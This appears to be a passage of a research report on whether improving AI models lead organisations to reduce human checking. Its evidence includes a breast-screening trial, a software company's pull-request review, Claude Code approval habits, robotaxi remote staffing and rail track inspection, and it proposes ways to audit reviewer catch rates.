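MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on past screening examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but to 44.5 percent of the interval cancers, compared with 45.0 percent for the old version. The upgrade therefore seems to have mainly improved detection of cancers that radiologists could already find.

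The researchers are keeping the trial's mammograms so that they can run later versions of the software on them. This will show how those versions score the same images, but not how radiologists would behave when working with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a more accurate AI made the human-AI team worse because people relied on it too much. In the terms of the claims office, the researchers can use the stored images to measure a change in p but not in α.

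With a better version of the AI, programmes may also want to cut human reading further. In the interim results, examinations that scored 1 to 7 accounted for about two-thirds of the remaining readings in the AI group and six of its 244 detected cancers. A programme that stopped having people read them would save far more time than MASAI did. The trial provides no evidence that this would be safe, because a radiologist read all of those examinations.

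The radiologists were also unusually practised. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. Each radiologist rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so they all kept reading without AI about half of the time. Radiologists in a programme that adopts the software everywhere would lose that practice. Lång and colleagues also warn that good results could lead people to rely on the AI too much over time.

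The trial showed no sign of this. The gain in detection was 20 percent among the first 80,000 women and 29 percent overall. Hernström and colleagues think the increase may reflect radiologists learning to use the software and trusting it more. But the trial enrolled women for only 20 months, and more trust could help at first and do harm later. In this region the second radiologist also sees the first one's verdict, so the trial does not show how one reader with AI compares with two who work independently, as the German programme requires.

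### A company that doubled its code

In software development, people have reduced how much they check each case without a trial. A pull request is a programmer's proposal to change shared code, and a colleague normally reviews it before it is merged. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

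| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
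| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests per developer reached 2.09 times the early-2025 level, and by the end of the period the company labelled about 90 percent of them as written by AI. AI probably didn't cause all of that growth. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted AI, relative to coworkers in the same month, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

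The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. If the early shares in the table apply to the early-2025 volume, the number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Total review grew while review per pull request shrank, as can happen in the claims office when a better model brings in more claims.

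An approval without comment, like a claims reviewer's initials, could follow careful reading or none at all. He and colleagues did not measure reading time, but they found that people took more care over some AI-written code. After allowing for size, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging, though part of that time may be waiting. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

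Better models may have contributed to the cut in review, but the study can't isolate their effect because three leading models came out during a period when developers were using AI more each month. When He and colleagues tested a fake release date in August 2025, a month without a launch, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The growth in volume is a simpler explanation for the cut. Reviewers could not keep up, and the target counted only merged pull requests.

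### A flat revert rate

Developers can undo a bad change by reverting it. The share of pull requests that were reverted declined slightly over the period, and it did not rise when a developer adopted AI. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they list several reasons for caution. The company might go further and conclude that the lost human review had been worth little.

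Like Meta's overturn rate, the revert rate counts only the errors people notice. As an invented example, suppose 2 percent of changes contain a serious fault, and developers notice and revert half of those changes. If lighter review doubled the faulty share to 4 percent and people noticed only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate would still be 1 percent. People who review less code probably understand less of it, so they may well notice fewer faults. The revert rate also leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as code becoming harder to maintain, and AI-written code grew fastest only in the last few months of the data.

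Developers can also repair a fault with a new pull request instead of reverting the old one, especially when AI makes repairs easy to write. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times at the April 2026 level of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. That could mean more bugs, or that developers finally had time for old ones. To find out, He and colleagues looked at what pull request authors did in the week after merging an AI-written change. These authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code, but also more likely, by about the same amount, to open a new feature there, which suggests that they were simply busier. The test misses fixes by anyone other than the original author.

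The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality. It fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues treat as nearly flat, but a pull request counts as merged whether the person who approved it studied it or never read it.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Some programmers now supervise an AI agent while it works instead of reviewing its code afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how users' supervision changes with experience. Blockchain News reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent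 for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in when they need to. If so, they have replaced approval of every action, which resembles the claims office's review of every letter, with something closer to a supervisor's general monitoring. A user who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day may be reading very little, and so may lose almost no oversight by giving up the clicks.

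However, the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users are watching closely. Users who approve each action can stop Claude by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt, and some of the rise may come from users giving up that step. Experienced users may also give Claude harder work that goes wrong more often. Longer turns leave more time to interrupt, and the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. In the 91 percent of turns without an interruption, the user may have watched and been satisfied or may not have been watching. The Decoder took the same figures to mean that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

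Whether approval or interruption works better also depends on the kind of error. Approval can stop an action before it happens, such as deleting a database, while an interruption usually comes too late. Interrupting works better for slow mistakes, such as an agent spending 20 minutes on the wrong problem, which a user who judges one action at a time may not see. Fewer approvals and more interruptions therefore probably mean less oversight of sudden, irreversible errors and may mean more oversight of gradual ones. To find out, Anthropic would need to know what share of errors users catch in each mode, but the study reports no error rates.

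The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. They signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so they averaged about five sessions a day. People who found Claude unreliable had probably left by then. Anthropic adds that some of the shift may come from users changing a default setting they never liked. The longest turns also grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out, so users were probably responding to their own experience at least as much as to better models.

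### Volume, errors, feedback and who decides

| | Breast screening | Software company | Claude Code users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Set by how many women attend | Pull requests up 3.1 times | Longest turns nearly doubled |
| Cost of an error | A cancer found late | Usually a repair, sometimes an outage | Usually lost time, sometimes lost data |
| Feedback on missed errors | Up to two years, through a registry | Minutes to years, if anyone notices | Seconds if the user is watching |
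| Who cuts the checking | Health authorities | Reviewers, then the company | Each user |

Because screening volume is fixed, dropping a second reading saves a radiologist's time, and it misses more cancers only if the remaining reading is worse. At the software company, the time AI saved went into writing more code, so reviewers became busier even though each change got less attention. The screening programme would be in a similar position if it used the saved time to invite more women, although it has said little about doing so.

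Part of the difference in care is reasonable, because most bad code is far easier to undo than a late cancer is to treat. Under the claims-office formula, a low L justifies a short review. A quick approval is sensible for a spelling correction but reckless for a change to a payment system. The data from He and colleagues do not show which kind of change reviewers approved without comment.

In Sweden, the registry captured errors that radiologists didn't know they had made, although this took more than two years of follow-up. Software developers can get feedback within minutes when a program crashes, but faults that cause no crash may stay hidden for years. Fast feedback therefore helps a developer fix a particular mistake, but the company still won't know from it how many others remain.

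In cancer screening, the people who decide to cut readings can consult a randomized trial, although many Swedish regions had already begun using AI support before its final results came out. At the software company, the executive who set the target measured output, and reviewers with twice the work gave each change less attention. A Claude Code user who turns off approvals bears much of the harm from a mistake, and so has a better incentive to prevent one than most reviewers do. But the user is relying on recent sessions in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

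## What staffing and audit records could prove substitution?

Researchers in the Swedish screening trial could measure the effect of lighter checking because they recorded both the radiologists' readings and the cancers the radiologists missed. To tell whether a firm checks less because its model improved, an outsider needs similar records for the same kind of work over time: the model's error rate before review (p), the minutes of review per case (m), the number of cases (N), the loss from an error (L to the firm, H to everyone) and the harm from errors that get through. Most firms publish one figure at most, usually a headcount.

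Headcount alone can't settle the question. Suppose the claims office cuts its own reviewers' hours by 59 percent, from about 1,300 a month to 540. Each of the last four rows below produces that cut. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| What happened | p | Claims a month | Review time per claim | Wrong letters a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10,000 | 7.8 min | 20 |
| Better model | 1% | 10,000 | 3.2 min | 20 |
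| Budget cut, same model | 10% | 10,000 | 3.2 min | 200 |
| Fewer claims | 10% | 4,100 | 7.8 min | 8 |
| Contractor takes over part of the review | 10% | 10,000 | 7.8 min | 20 |

Substitution occurs only in the case with the better model. The budget cut produces the same staffing and review-time figures but ten times as many wrong letters. Headcount can also hide substitution, as when a better model triples the number of claims and total review time rises.

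Job postings are even weaker evidence, because many other things affect hiring. Rost and Stephany cite research by Lambert and Schindler, who found that the jobs most exposed to AI are often ones people can do from home. The link between AI and the decline in junior hiring weakens once researchers account for both AI exposure and remote work. Arntz and colleagues attribute the German decline mainly to recession. Postings also rarely make clear whether the new employee will do the work or check an AI's work.

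### Turning the baseline into a test

Data could contradict the formula for the best review time, m* = (1/α) × ln(αpL/c). With α at 0.5, each tenfold fall in the error rate p cuts review by 4.6 minutes a claim, whether p falls from 10 to 1 percent or from 5 to 0.5 percent. The office's residual loss stays at $2 a claim until review stops.

A researcher with monthly records from many offices could estimate this equation:

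m = β × ln(p) + γ × ln(N) + δ × ln(L) + firm effect + month effect + error

The firm effect is a constant for each office that absorbs lasting differences between offices, such as having an unusually cautious manager. The month effect absorbs changes that affect every office at once, such as a recession. In the baseline, β and δ are both 1/α, or 2 minutes, and γ is zero. A negative γ would suggest that hiring lags behind volume, as it did at the software company.

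| Estimate of β | Checking per case as the model improves | Total checking as the model improves |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Falls | Falls, unless cases grow faster than review time shrinks |
| Zero | Stays the same | Rises if the firm handles more cases |
| Negative | Rises | Rises, unless the firm handles far fewer cases |

Because the equation holds N fixed, β leaves out any extra work that the better model attracts. To estimate the effect on total review time, the researcher should use the logarithm of that total (N × m) as the outcome and drop N from the right side. The office that triples its claims would show a β of 2 in the first equation and a coefficient of about −0.09 in the second, so its review time per claim falls while its total review time rises slightly.

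Leaving out L can hide substitution. If an office adopts a better model and uses it on claims with ten times as much at stake, its reviews still take 7.8 minutes, and an equation without L would estimate β as zero. Offices that have stopped reviewing also need to be analyzed separately, because further model improvements can't reduce their review time below zero.

A positive β shows that firms check less, but not whether anyone is worse off. To test that, the researcher can replace m with the logarithm of the share of cases sent out with errors. A coefficient of 1 on ln(p) would mean that customers got the full benefit of the better model, and a coefficient of zero would mean that lighter review cancelled that benefit, as the exponential catch curve predicts. The inverse-linear curve predicts 0.5 and the ten-minute checklist predicts −1, so the estimate would also help identify how reviewers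 find errors.

### Separating the model's effect from everything else

Self-reported error rates can make substitution appear to have happened when it has not. Suppose the true error rate stays at 1 percent, but the office runs short of money and cuts review from 3.2 to 1.4 minutes. Reviewers now find 50 errors in 10,000 claims instead of 80, so the recorded error rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5 percent. Using the recorded rates in the equation gives a β of about 3.9, nearly twice what real substitution would give, even though the model did not change. The error rate must therefore come from an independent sample.

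Firms also choose when to upgrade, and a manager who already plans to cut staff may buy a better model to make the cut easier to defend. Staggered releases help because they let researchers compare customers who have the new model with customers who don't. If one supplier moves its customers to a new model in March and another does so in September, a researcher can compare the two groups over the summer. The comparison works best with offices that haven't switched yet, since those that switched earlier may still be reducing staff. It fails if everyone gets the model on the same day. A test by He and colleagues with a fake release date shows how easily a general trend can pass for the effect of a launch.

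An insurance renewal can change how much an office stands to lose from an error without changing its model. Policies renew throughout the year, so an insurer that introduces an AI exclusion removes cover from some offices months before others. An office that loses 60 percent cover should add 1.8 minutes to each review at any error rate where it was already reviewing. If offices add this time after losing cover but don't adjust their reviews when their models improve, they probably weigh losses sensibly but misjudge their models. Comparing offices that lost cover earlier and later would mislead if insurers withdrew cover first from the offices they considered careless.

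Researchers can use legal size thresholds to test for substitution in the other direction, where required oversight leads firms to buy cheaper models. If a law requires a minimum review time only of firms above a certain size, researchers can compare the models bought by firms just above and just below the threshold. Some firms will stay small to avoid the rule, which makes the comparison unreliable. Illinois's audit law has a revenue threshold, but probably too few frontier developers are near it for this comparison.

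Randomization removes most of these doubts. An office could randomly assign claims to two, four or six minutes of review and have a second person check all of them. This would measure the catch curve directly, but it would not show how much review managers choose when they get a new model. To measure that, a large insurer could give the new model to a random half of its regional offices and let every office set its own review times.

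### Who holds the records

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review logs | The firm or its review contractor | Minutes per case, cases per reviewer | How closely anyone read |
| Override rates | The firm or its review contractor | How often reviewers change the model's output | Errors that reviewers missed |
| Planted-error results | The firm or its review contractor | The catch rate | Real errors that look different |
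| Audit samples | Internal and outside auditors | Error rates before and after review | Errors that auditors can't see |
| Job postings | Job sites | Planned hiring | Current staff and contractors |
| Insurers' questionnaires | Insurers and brokers | What many firms report each year | Whether the answers are true |
| Remote staff for self-driving cars | The car companies | Staff per car, trip or mile | How often staff change what a car does |
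| Track inspection waivers | The US rail regulator | When a railroad may inspect less | How much less it inspects |

Insurers may have the most valuable unused records. They hold yearly answers from many firms and pay those firms' claims, so they could link oversight to harm without asking anyone for new data. However, a yes-or-no answer about human review isn't enough to determine m. Private staffing records for self-driving cars have become partly public, and the rail regulator's decisions are already public.

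### Remote staff per self-driving car

A self-driving car can request advice from a remote worker in a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Aurora (2026), how often this happens and how they staff the work. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to disclose how often it happens.

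Aurora records each session and links it to the worker's user ID. May Mobility keeps a database of interactions, which managers use to find sessions that staff could have handled better. Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time.

Waymo published the most data. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at a time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. The fleet drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. If 70 agents are on duty around the clock, Waymo pays for roughly 1.8 minutes of remote staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. This is close to what m measures in the claims office.

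Waymo also told Markey that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that staffing "will change accordingly". This is a plan to substitute better software for human staff, at least per mile. Outsiders cannot test the claim because Waymo gave no earlier staffing figure and withheld the request rate as a trade secret.

The request rate would be an imperfect stand-in for p anyway. The car sends a request when it is uncertain, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. A car that is confidently wrong sends no request, so the rate can fall because the software improved or because it became overconfident. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

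Motional's figures need the same caution because they don't show whether remote interactions became less frequent overall. The company told Markey that help with unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 and makes up about 6 percent now. Suppose there were 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the rate of other interactions stayed at 10, the total would now be about 11. If it rose to 94, the total would still be 100.

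An average ratio also hides busy periods, when a firm that has ample staff on an average day can have far too few. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars, and emergency responders reported delays of up to 53 minutes in reaching companies, according to Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. With 70 agents and an assumed two minutes per car, the last car would wait about 43 minutes.

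California came close to requiring the missing data. California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes an early version of a bill, SB 1246, that would have required staffing records, monthly published counts of incidents in which people took or needed control, and at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. Another version of the bill set the ratio at 1:5. The committee noted that studies had recommended anything from 1:2 to 1:12 and estimated Waymo's ratio at roughly 1:40. A fixed ratio would have had the same fault as a fixed five-minute review, but the staffing records would have been useful whatever the ratio.

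The law that the governor signed on September 30, 2026 contains neither, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). From July 2028, companies must send the state quarterly records of how fast their local technicians reach incidents and how they respond to breakdowns and emergencies. The state will publish summaries by manufacturer. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* outlines separate rules that require data on miles travelled, collisions, system failures and stalled vehicles. California will therefore have figures for volume and harm and a rough proxy for the error rate, but no regularly published data on remote staff.

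China may offer a cleaner test. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) reports that regulators there long required about one remote operator for every three cars and have since loosened the rule. If cities loosened it at different times, researchers could compare their crash rates.

### Track inspection

US railroads, unlike most firms, give researchers a public date from which they may check less. Federal rules written in 1971 set how often people must inspect track by eye. A railroad can run as many automated inspections as it likes, using lasers and other equipment to measure the track's geometry. But it can't reduce visual inspections of its main lines without a waiver from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), as Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* explains.

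In 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) temporarily suspended one safety requirement so that BNSF could test automated track inspection (*Approval of BNSF Railway Company Test Program To Evaluate Automated Track Inspection*, 2018). In tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern, human inspections fell from twice a week to twice a month. The railroads say that safety improved, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. The FRA later slowed its handling of requests like BNSF's and missed its own deadlines (FreightWaves, *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*), and a federal appeals court ordered it to let BNSF expand. On December 5, 2025, the FRA approved a five-year waiver for the industry (Lassen, 2025, *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*).

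The railroads' requests to make fewer than two visual inspections a week are evidence of substitution. A railroad would have no reason to ask if it thought both inspections were worth their cost. The railroads' managers evidently regard automated and visual inspection as substitutes, at least when they count only their companies' own costs.

The extent of the waiver is less clear. The Hill reports that the FRA did not go quite as far as the railroads had in their tests, and AASHTO Journal's *FRA Waiver for Automated Track Inspection Technology* describes only minor changes to other inspections. According to FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks*, a union expects the waiver to eliminate jobs.

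A court order or a policy change in Washington is unlikely to depend on the condition of a particular stretch of track, so both are useful sources of variation. The choice of test lines could bias the results if a railroad picks its best track. In a letter objecting to the railroads' request, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) said the freight derailment rate had fallen by 18 percent the year before, so researchers who simply compared derailments before and after the waiver could credit it with a decline that was already under way. Researchers would also need data on derailments by cause, because an inspector may notice a loose bolt or a blocked drain that geometry measurements miss.

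### Working one audit

Suppose the claims office has a 1 percent model and 3.2-minute reviews, and its reviewers catch 80 percent of errors. It then adopts a newer model, and an auditor wants to know whether the catch rate has fallen to 70 percent. The number of planted errors needed in each period is about

7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² = 290

The 7.85 reflects a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The terms in brackets measure how much the two results vary by luck, and 0.1 is the fall itself. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more planted errors, about 1,090 in each period for a drop from 80 to 75 percent.

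Reviewers catch 232 of the 290 planted errors before the change and 203 after it, a fall of 10 percentage points with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 17. If the newer model still gets 1 percent of claims wrong, 30 wrong letters go out per 10,000 claims instead of 20, and residual harm rises from $6 to $9 a claim. One round costs about $3,800, including $10 to prepare each planted error and the cost of review time, or 38 cents a claim in a month with 10,000 claims.

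Real errors are too rare for this purpose. Even if someone could identify every error, collecting 290 would take about three months for the model with a 1 percent error rate and more than two years for one with a 0.1 percent rate.

The review logs help explain the fall. If reviews still take 3.2 minutes, α has dropped from 0.5 to 0.37, and either the reviewers are less attentive or the model's errors are subtler. If reviews have shortened to 2.4 minutes, the lost time accounts for the whole fall with α unchanged, and a manager either chose the shorter reviews or allowed them. To separate inattention from subtler errors, the auditor can plant the same kinds of error in both periods and add a second batch copied from the new model's errors. A lower catch rate on the old kinds points to the reviewers, while a lower rate only on the new kinds points to the model.

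Staff turnover can make the audit inconclusive. Suppose the office replaced all four of its reviewers between the two periods, and individual catch rates typically differ from the average by about six points. The difference between the two teams' average catch rates would then have a standard error of about four points from the change of reviewers alone, and the audit could not reliably detect a ten-point fall, however many errors it planted. The audit should therefore test the same people in both rounds.

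The auditor also needs the error rate. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 10 to 1 percent takes about 100 thoroughly checked claims in each period, while detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 4,700.

### What a firm could publish

Waymo told Markey that detailed operating figures would give competitors insight into its engineering progress. May Mobility said that companies define such measures differently, so the numbers could mislead. A firm can answer much of both objections by publishing changes relative to its own past figures. The table shows what the claims office might release after it moves from the 10 percent model to the 1 percent model and triples its claims.

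| Figure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases handled | 100 | 300 |
| Model's error rate before review, from an independent sample | 100 | 10 |
| Human review time per case, including contractors | 100 | 41 |
| Average cost of an error | 100 | 100 |
| Planted errors that reviewers missed | 2% | 20% |

The first four rows are index numbers, with the old model set at 100. An outsider with only this table can work out that total review time rose by 23 percent. The error rate fell to a tenth of its old level, but the share of errors that reviewers missed rose tenfold, so each customer is as likely as before to get a wrong decision, and three times as many customers will get one. The table does not include actual staff numbers, minutes, prices or error rates.

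The firm should report the sample size beside each figure. With 290 planted errors, a 2 percent miss rate means about six misses, and the true rate could be from 1 to 4 percent. The firm should also give the date of each model change and recalculate old figures whenever a definition changes, so that a correction doesn't look like a real change, as could have happened with Meta's Danish moderators.

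Chatrath and colleagues offer a format for the rest. Their procedure produces a "deployment profile" that states the review policy, the reliability achieved and the statistical confidence in it, the amount of human review, the cost, and the conditions under which the results hold. A firm could publish all of that except the cost. The conditions matter because a catch rate measured on water-damage claims may not apply to theft claims.

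Competitors could still infer how fast the model is improving, so a firm might delay publication by six months. It could also have an outside auditor draw the samples and plant the errors. In 2025, Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote-assistance program, which included several days at one of its centers. In its account of the audit, Waymo mentions checks on training, daily operations and whether the agents' work counted as assistance rather than driving, but no catch rate.
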